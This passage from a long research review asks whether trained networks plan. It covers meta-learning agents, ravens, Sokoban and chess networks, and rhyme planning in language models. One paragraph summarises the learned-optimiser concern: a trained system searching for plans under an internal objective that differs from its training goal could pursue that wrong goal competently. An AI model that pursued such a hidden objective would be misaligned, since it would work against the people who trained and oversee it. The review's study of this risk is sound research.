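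Wang and colleagues concluded that one learning algorithm had produced a second one inside the network, and that the brain's prefrontal cortex might acquire model-based learning in the same way. The result is good evidence that training on reward can produce a controller that uses the structure of its task, but weaker evidence of lookahead, because the fixed rule and running estimate that Akam and colleagues described would be enough to produce the same behaviour. Transitions never reversed, there were only two hidden situations, and the network had a million training trials in which to learn the right response to each.

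The further analyses don't settle the matter. Several past trials influenced the network's choices, which counts against a habit based on the last trial alone but not against a running estimate. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's reward prediction errors (the differences between expected and actual reward) with those of a planner and found a close match (r² = 0.89). But that planner tracked which second-stage state was currently good, so a learner with the same estimate and a fixed rule would probably have produced very similar errors.

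Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that the activity of such networks acts as a belief about which task they are in, and that this helps to explain the model-based results. Their experiments support this. On this account, the network is loosely reactive, and its memory accounts for much of the behaviour that people had credited to planning. Li (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, still considered it unclear which algorithm emerges from training.

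### The ravens

Similar disagreements arise over animals that seem to prepare for the future. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested ravens (five, according to Gizmodo) on two activities outside their natural repertoire. The birds learned to use a stone to get food from a puzzle box and to trade a token, a bottle cap, with a human for food.

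*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) reconstructs the design in detail. Each bird had at least 8 training trials with the stone and 35 with the token. It also spent five minutes with distractors, objects that never brought food. In the tests it had to choose one item from a tray holding the stone or token and three distractors. Usually it could use the stone or token only after a delay. In two of the experiments the tray also held a small piece of food that the bird could eat at once. The table lists the experiments in the order the birds did them.

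| Delay before use | Small food on the tray | Trials with stone | Trials with token | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 14 | 36 | 25% |
| 15 minutes | yes | 14 | 14 | 20% |
| 17 hours | no | 6 | 6 | 25% |
| none | yes | 14 | 14 | 20% |

The ravens did far better than chance, though press accounts differ on the rates. According to Scientific American, they chose the stone nearly 80% of the time with a 15-minute delay, and successfully used the tools they had selected 86% of the time. KQED gives success rates of 86% after 15 minutes and 88% after 17 hours. Faunalytics' *Ravens Are Better At Planning Than 4-Year-Olds* reports that the ravens exchanged 78% of the tokens they selected, and that one female lowered the average for the stone by working out how to open the box without it. According to Inverse's *Ravens Are Smarter Than Human Children*, the birds succeeded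 73% of the time when they had to give up an immediate reward.

Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan for such events, exert self-control and take account of how far off an event is. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf published a critique the same year. Before the first test, the ravens had learned that the stone and token led to food and that the distractors didn't. A bird might therefore pick the stone because it had become attractive, and use it later because the box was there. *Great apes can defer exchange*, an earlier study that Osvath co-wrote, had acknowledged the same possibility for apes trained extensively with a token.

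### Lind's simulation

Lind tested whether this explanation could account for the figures. His simulated animal stores v, the value of doing something in a given situation, and w, the value of the situation itself. When action B takes it from situation S to situation S′, the two change by

Δv = α · (u(S′) + w(S′) − v),

Δw = α · (u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)),

where u(S′) is the inborn value of S′, such as the value of food, and α is the learning rate. Because w(S′) appears in both formulas, a situation that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A dog trainer relies on it when a click that has often preceded food becomes a reward.

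Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the good food to 6, that of the small food to 2 and the initial value of every action to 1. If we ignore the small penalties he assigned to actions, eight successful trials raise the value of taking the stone from 1 to about 3.1, and five unrewarded encounters lower the value of taking a distractor to about 0.3. The 35 training trials with the token raise its value to almost 6. The animal then prefers the token to the small food on the tray, which looks like self-control but requires no effort to resist the small food. Lengthening the delay, even to overnight, makes little difference because these values are long-term memories.

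In 500 simulated animals, these rules reproduced the main pattern of the ravens' choices. They underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, which Lind attributes to the real birds' long experience with people and objects. A simpler version without w failed because taking a stone never brings food immediately, so it never gains value. The simulated animal that succeeded was reactive in a loose sense, since it had stored values but couldn't imagine an outcome.

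Lind also simulated a 2006 experiment in which Mulcahy and Call had bonobos and orangutans save tools for an hour or overnight. The simulation reproduced the apes' weaker performance, perhaps because they had had less training and no time with the distractors beforehand. It fit worst in a control condition where two new apes received food for bringing back the tool without having to use it. They brought it on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. Mulcahy and Call took this as a sign that the other apes had been planning to use their tools. Lind's explanation, that the connection between tool and food was less clear in the control, is plausible, but he added it after the fact.

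The simulation shows that associative learning could have produced most of these results, but not that it did. Lind claims only that nobody can rule it out. He didn't fit a planner to the same data, and a reasonably good planner would also choose the stone.

Osvath and Kabadayi had answered the earlier critics in 2018 by defining flexible planning as decisions about futures beyond the animal's current senses, in domains for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated animal meets this definition. It acts in a way that brings food later, with no food in sight. The definition covers any useful anticipation, so meeting it doesn't show whether the ravens looked ahead, which the critics doubted.

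Suddendorf and Taylor later joined Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues in a test with a different design, reported in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). The team showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects 5 minutes later and gave them access to the apparatus 10 minutes after that. Showing the apparatus first lets an experimenter vary the right object with the task, so that choosing one generally attractive object every time is not enough. A crow could still have learned to pick a particular tool after seeing a particular apparatus. The team concluded that the crows had planned, but noted that two decades of research had produced no consensus on whether animals plan.

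### What a better test would need

A test of lookahead has to change what leads to what, not just introduce new objects. In another simulation by Wang and colleagues, a network with fixed weights was shown two unfamiliar images every six trials, and choosing one of them was always rewarded. After training, the successful networks needed only one trial to find out which, using a rule they had learned in training. Reversing the transitions or swapping the ends of two routes would change the relationships such a rule depends on.

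The intermediate steps also must not have been rewarded earlier, or at least not in a way that could explain the choice by itself. The ravens' stone failed this requirement before testing began, and the food they received during the tests increased its value further. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as in devaluation experiments.

Finally, researchers have to fit rival models to the same choices, including models of habit that have a memory and a good description of the task. This takes a lot of data. If a planning model predicts choices better than its closest rival by an average of 0.005 in log-probability per trial, 200 trials favour it by less than 3 to 1, while 10,000 trials favour it by more than 10²¹ to 1.

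The three 1993 criteria include none of these requirements. Goal association can come from rewarding every step, as it did for carbot. A hierarchical description summarises a run but doesn't predict what the car would do if something changed, so it can't be compared with a rival model's predictions. Strategy persistence comes closest to a test because it involves a disturbance. But carbot had met walls throughout its training, and nobody compared its recovery with that of a network without memory.

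Testing for persistence can even rank a controller that doesn't plan above one that does. Suppose a car has learned two corridors to the light and prefers the shorter one. Someone blocks the far end of that corridor, places the car just in front of the block so that the car can discover it, and then returns the car to the start. A car that plans takes the longer corridor at once, so an observer sees no interruption or recovery. A car with stored values drives into the shorter corridor, hits the block, backs out and eventually reaches the light. By the 1993 criteria, the second car demonstrates plan-like behaviour better.

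Even the corridor test isn't conclusive, because a car could rehearse with a world model before anyone returned it to the start, then choose correctly from its revised values. A shorter pause would leave less time for rehearsal but couldn't rule it out. Akam and colleagues suggest recording neural activity when behaviour alone can't distinguish the strategies.

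## Do game-playing networks trained without a planner plan internally?

Akam and colleagues suggest recording neural activity, which is much easier in an artificial network than in an animal because researchers can read every unit, change any of them, and rerun the same situation. Meeden did this on a small scale when she held one protoplan input steady and the car stopped zigzagging. Later researchers have done similar experiments on much larger networks that play Sokoban and chess.

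### Why Sokoban punishes short-sighted moves

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square ahead if nothing is in the way. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. The levels in the studies below have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

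The reward can also mislead a short-sighted agent. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, but that box may then block the only way to another target.

### Extra computation before the first move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan from reward alone. Their network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. The same weights update every square's list from its current values and those of its neighbours. The version that worked best has three layers of this memory and makes three passes, called ticks, through them before each move. The memory carries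 over to the next move, so the network isn't strictly reactive. No part of it is built to simulate moves or represent a search tree, and the training was model-free.

After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of unseen test levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and a network designed to simulate future states with a learned model solved 84%. With seven boxes on the board instead of four, the first network's success rate fell by only 3.5%.

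"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) defined planning by behaviour. Under this definition, a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time. To test the last property, the researchers made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each Sokoban level. The board did not change during these steps, but the networks kept updating their memory. With the extra steps, the networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not arranged like the board, didn't improve.

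This gain is only weak evidence of planning, because the memory is blank at the start of a level and a network might need a few steps to fill it with information about the board, without working out any consequences. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and examined what the extra steps changed. In levels where an early mistake could block completion, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time, but six extra steps prevented this.

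The network also seemed to take extra time without being made to, sometimes walking in a circle back to where it had started before pushing anything. During these circles, the future moves that Taufeeque and colleagues could read from its memory changed 60% faster than at other times. They also trained a network with a "do nothing" action that carried a slightly smaller penalty than moving. This network spent about as many steps on such circles as the original, but did nothing in more of them. This suggests that the circles give the network time to compute.

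### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. This is close to what "explicit planning" means in this report, and it doesn't require a separate world model.

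They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and chose two to look for:

- whether the agent will step onto this square again, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off this square again, and in which direction

Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe for each fact. If g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for a square, the probe calculates a score for each answer k,

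l_k = w_k · g,

and picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, such a probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much calculation of its own. The probes predicted both facts far better than similar probes that saw only the board, which means that the network had already done most of the work of predicting its own future moves.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths developed over several ticks, some growing forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In one example, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. In another, the network changed which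 box it would push to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions steadily better.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network has plans. A change from a blocked route to an open one looks like the result of an evaluation, but the arrows don't show what caused it.

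### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network used the information behind the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed it. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, which the agent normally ignored. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory:

g′ = g + w_never.

At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with weights from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

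| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the other arrows changed to fit the new route. This suggests that the intervention changed the whole plan and didn't just force a few moves. The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, but their results varied greatly from one probe to the next.

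These levels were handmade and had two clear routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on difficult levels from a standard collection, measuring whether an intervention changed the relevant action in the intended way. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts, where 100 is perfect. For the best-case figure, they tried every alternative direction or choice and counted a success if any worked.

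| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted about as well as the probe for the agent's direction, but changing the representation it read almost never changed the network's behaviour. Accurate prediction by a probe is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the information. Only the probes for box directions passed both the prediction and intervention tests convincingly. They also predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and a list of box movements contains most of the information needed to solve a level.

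### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights that produce the arrows. The network's three layers have 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that they could read the plan from 59 of them without a probe, and they called these path channels. In a "box right" channel, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will go right.

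They tested this interpretation by erasing the information that selected channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 random path channels, which still caused a drop of 41.3%. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best-case figure for the box probe. For the agent's own movements, direct changes worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had done worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

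A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how the values around a square affect that square at the next update. Taufeeque and colleagues found several kinds that build the plan between them:

- Some kernels respond to the visible board and start short paths at boxes and targets.
- Plan extension kernels lengthen a path by one square. In a "box right" channel, the forward kernel copies a high value one square to the right, and the backward kernel copies it one square to the left.
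- Turn kernels pass a value from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue.
- Other kernels make the directions at a square compete, so that the strongest suppresses the rest.

The network also puts negative values at walls. The extension kernels copy these along a path as they do positive ones, so a blocked path weakens from the blocked end backwards, and another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at some walls to be positive in one level, the network drew its route straight through the wall.

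A separate set of channels converts the box's path into moves for the agent. To push a box down, for example, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies the "box down" values one square up. Some channels also store pushes that are far in the future. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

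### A small board, step by step

The small level below shows how these parts work together. Walls surround the grid, and the agent can use the empty squares in the first row and column to get behind the box.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Row 2 | floor | A (box) | B | C |
| Row 3 | floor | D | wall | wall |
| Row 4 | floor | E | F | target |

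Pushing the box right or down brings it equally close to the target. But if the agent pushes it right twice, the box ends up at C, with walls to the right and below, and the level is lost. The solution is down, down, right, right.

The following calculation imitates the mechanism with invented weights. Every possible push has a value between −1 and 1. The two pushes from A start at 0.5, as does the push from F that would put a box on the target. The push down from C runs into a wall, so its value stays at −1. In each round, the calculation adds to the value of each remaining push half the value of the push before it and half the value of the push after it on the same route.

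| Round | A right | B right | C down | A down | D down | E right | F right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.13 | −0.81 | −1 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −0.28 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 2, the paths from the box and the target reach neighbouring squares, D and E, and from then on they strengthen each other. The wall weakens the push from B in round 2 and from A in round 3. In the real network, the two directions at A would also suppress each other, widening the gap between them.

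After two rounds, right and down are still tied at A, and the network needs one more round before it has a reason to choose down. Standing still at the start of a level can therefore improve the result, because it gives the network time for more rounds before it moves.

### How much of this is planning?

The extension kernels contain part of a world model. Nobody programmed in the fact that a box pushed right from A ends up at B, but the kernels shift the values accordingly. The network uses this information for lookahead: it computes where pushes lead before the agent makes them, and the result determines what the agent does. The activity map in Robinson and colleagues' bridge-building animals found routes in a similar way, but the researchers designed that map. Here, model-free training produced the whole arrangement, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels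 in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

This network plans explicitly when it plays Sokoban, although nobody built a planner into it. So we can't conclude that a trained network doesn't plan just because it has no built-in planner. But this result doesn't show that carbot plans. Carbot's network was tiny, its reward encouraged each good move separately, and nobody has found anything similar inside it.

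Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious, saying they "partially" reverse-engineered the network and found a "planning-like" algorithm. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also could not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the route for no good reason.

The network also chooses between routes differently from a textbook planner, favouring the one that connects first. In one test, researchers started it off with two partly drawn routes to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares missing, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The first route to connect is usually the shortest, because paths grow at a limited speed, but nothing in the path channels measures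 length.

The network also struggled on boards much larger than the ones it trained on, which were all ten squares by ten, including the outer walls. Its final stage can't handle other sizes, but with a small replacement for that stage, the network solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide and failed on larger ones. Its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. Larger multipliers could make the paths get stuck in loops and change chaotically. A conventional search program would take longer on a bigger board, but its plan wouldn't fade with distance.

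Alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems pursuing the goals people intend, are particularly interested in whether networks search internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimizer, as a trained system that searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This objective might differ from the one used in training, and the system could then pursue the wrong goal very competently. A goal-directed reactive controller such as the five-rule car does not search this way, so it isn't a learned optimiser in this sense, though it may still do harm. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network is a learned optimiser because it chooses between competing paths by the strength of their values. Whether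 they are right depends on how strictly "search" is defined. The earlier Taufeeque study, from 2024, concluded with low confidence that such a network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. The later work found that paths do compete, but the winner is the one that gains strength fastest, which is a rather indirect form of evaluation.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

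The Sokoban network can spread its planning over many steps because it has a memory. The chess program Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, can be used to test whether a network can plan without one. Leela normally combines a network with a separate tree search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They adapted it to receive just the current board, which it processes in a single pass through 15 layers to produce a probability for every legal move. The network keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information between squares.

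Leela's network learned to imitate the results of tree searches, so its training involved a planner. The experiments therefore show what can develop inside a network that has no planning component, but not what training on reward alone can produce.

Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it plays the knight move. To test this, they made a small change to the position that altered the best move, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activity for one square from the changed version into the original. When they copied the layer 10 activity for the square of the third move (h4 in the example), the odds of the right first move fell, on average, by enough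 to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the activity for most other squares had much less effect.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. The interventions show that the network relies on information about a later move.

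But the puzzles were unusually sharp, so heuristics were likely to fail, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. Jenner and colleagues also traced only one line of play, so they couldn't say whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela does consider more than one line, since disturbing the activity on the squares of one line often made it choose another. Cruz also found effects of the fifth and even the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although probes could read the seventh only poorly. The results varied greatly with the type of position. Probes could detect the opponent's moves, but altering the activity on those moves' squares had no significant direct effect.

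The version of Leela in these experiments has no memory, and the same board always produces the same probabilities, so from the outside it is as reactive as a controller can be. But it works out some consequences of its moves before it produces an output, so it doesn't belong with the reflexes of grade 1. Jonsson and Bäckström's agent that runs a planner at every step looks the same from the outside. Even if we know that a controller receives only the current input, we don't know how much it does with that input before it acts.

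### When the network looks ahead and plays something else

Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to each layer to see which move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a worse move. Of the 8,648 cases they studied closely, 45.6% were puzzles that end in checkmate.

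Leela still looked ahead in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found a similar pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But 87.3% of the unsolved puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. The later layers also put more weight on safe play than the earlier ones did.

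To test whether this caution was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. This is good evidence that caution affects the choice, but it doesn't show that every recovered move came from lookahead. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general collection that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network will solve more of them even if it calculates no better.

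In tests, the kind of tree search that supplies Leela's training targets gave the right move an average of 93.1% of the weight, so the targets weren't at fault. The network had probably learned to play cautiously, which works in most games, and did so where caution was inappropriate.

In these positions, Leela looks ahead but doesn't plan explicitly, because the moves it works out don't determine what it plays. Someone who predicted its move from the lookahead inside the network would therefore be wrong, and someone who saw only the move would conclude that the network had missed the sacrifice. When Leela's separate tree search is also running, the full program finds these moves given enough time, although the last layer's bias toward other moves slows the search.

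## Do language models prepare for later words or only seem to?

Without its search program, the chess network Leela takes in one position and produces one move. Similarly, a language model takes in all the text so far and produces probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This procedure doesn't try out several continuations before choosing one, so it has no built-in lookahead. Yet the resulting sentences end grammatically, and the poems rhyme.

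At each new token, the network can use the internal activity it computed for earlier ones, so it isn't strictly reactive. If it does no lookahead of its own, it is loosely reactive. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is planning explicitly in text, but it is harder to tell whether anything similar happens inside the network while it writes an ordinary sentence.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

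A language model's activity at one token often contains some information about later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something now because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. In breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. For example, a network might compute that the subject is plural to choose the right verb, and the same information would help it choose a pronoun ten words later.

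Ordinary training rewards both. The network uses the same weights at every position, and training reduces the total error over all positions. If ℓ_j is the error at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, training follows the gradient

Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i.

The terms with j > i adjust what the network computes at position i to reduce errors at later positions. Wu and colleagues' "myopic training" deletes these terms, leaving only those with j = i. Later positions can still use the earlier activity, but training no longer adjusts that activity to reduce their errors. The resulting increase in error, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

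They first tried this on an artificial task that makes preparation valuable. At each position n, a small two-layer network receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct answer is x_n. If it is on, the correct answer is

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10)).

The easy method is to compute and store the sine of each number as it arrives, then add up the sines when the switch comes on. Otherwise the network has to compute all ten sines in a single layer. But the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, so myopic training does not train the network to compute it early.

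| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Error after ordinary training | Error after myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A network that always output 0 would have an error of 1.26, so the myopic networks learned very little. Probes found the sine of the current number in the first layer of the ordinary networks, even when nine sines out of ten would go unused. This is clear evidence of pre-caching. The ordinary networks store sines because doing so reduced their errors in training, but this isn't lookahead, since they don't work out any later answer.

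On real text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch. The prediction error was 3.28 after ordinary training, 3.40 after myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. The myopic network therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context, although its training did not reward preparation for later tokens. They also trained a network that read its past activity from the ordinary GPT-2 but was itself optimised only to predict the next token. Its error was 3.26, so the ordinary network gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

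Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of what small language models do. Among the Pythia models, the gap grew with size between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching. This evidence is weaker because Wu and colleagues used each method to further train models that had already had ordinary training, so the gaps may partly reflect how well a model adapts to a change of method. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation.

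A small myopia gap also doesn't rule out planning. A comment on the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a model that answers "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To choose "An" rather than "A", the model needs some information about the noun. Using that information helps it predict the next token, so myopic training would reward it too. The gap measures preparation that brings no immediate benefit, so a network with no gap could still select some words in advance.

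### A rhyme chosen before the line

To find out whether a model has selected a later word, researchers have to look for a representation of that word in the model's internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement network that approximately reproduces Haiku's internal computations using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used this network to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing the activity in Haiku itself.

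Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with the sound of the first line and the topic of the second combining only at the last moment to produce "rabbit".

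When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. These changes worked only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the word they had added in 70% of cases. After a first line that ended in "light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

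The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made Haiku more likely to write "like", which leads naturally to "like a starving rabbit".

In these cases the stored word works rather like carbot's goal unit. Once someone sets it to "green", the network writes a line that leads to "green", even though the line then fails to rhyme. Haiku therefore represents a future action, and this representation determines what comes before it, which is a large part of explicit planning. It is less clear that Haiku finds the word by lookahead. A carrot and the sound of "grab it" might activate "rabbit" by association, without the network working out how a line could end with it. Two candidate words were active, but the experiments don't show that the network compared the lines each would require.

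Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their replacement network missed such features in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their examples as existence proofs from a biased sample. The rhyme study is therefore good evidence that a language model can plan a word several tokens ahead, but poor evidence of how often it does.

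### What should count as planning a word?

Two later studies turned the rhyme experiment into general criteria. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this requires no planning. They set two conditions:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word.
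- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

The second condition is harder to meet. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen applied the first condition to an experiment that others had taken as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. A probe could often predict which of four common animals would appear from the activity at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, its F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in most layers, where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had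 led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original usually remained. As with some of the Sokoban probes, good prediction did not mean that the network relied on what the probe read, although the model might also have stored its choice at other tokens.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used similar criteria. They require a feature that promotes a particular later token. Suppressing the feature must remove that token from the text, and must also change the next token and at least one token between the two. They gave Haiku's carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, and it replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word. Gemma therefore appears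 to have improvised, so two models can rhyme equally well by different methods.

The same team examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved, and found both planning and improvisation, sometimes within one answer. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the team suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

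This example fits planning, but the criteria are less strict than they look. Closing the bracket ends the instruction, so the "1" would have disappeared whatever the feature represented. An intervention that changes the next token can easily change or remove what follows. The case for planning therefore depends mostly on whether the feature represents a later "1", which the team inferred from the tokens it tends to promote. In another task, they traced the plan for a "2" in a formula back to the word "find". A language model can't read ahead in its prompt, so if "find" came before the formula's name, no feature at that word could contain a plan to use that formula.

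### Does planning depend on size?

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model had to write "an" if it was going to write "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

In a similar task, the small models could work out the correct number but did not use it to choose the verb. After a story in which all but one of the dogs leave, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

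The models had features for the planned words, such as "accountant". When Hanna and Ameisen switched these features off, "an" became less likely. In examples where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The same changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and needs no preparation. Even the models with 4 and 8 billion weights had some of this mechanism. In Spanish, however, the models often failed to choose the feminine article "la", and changing planning features had little effect.

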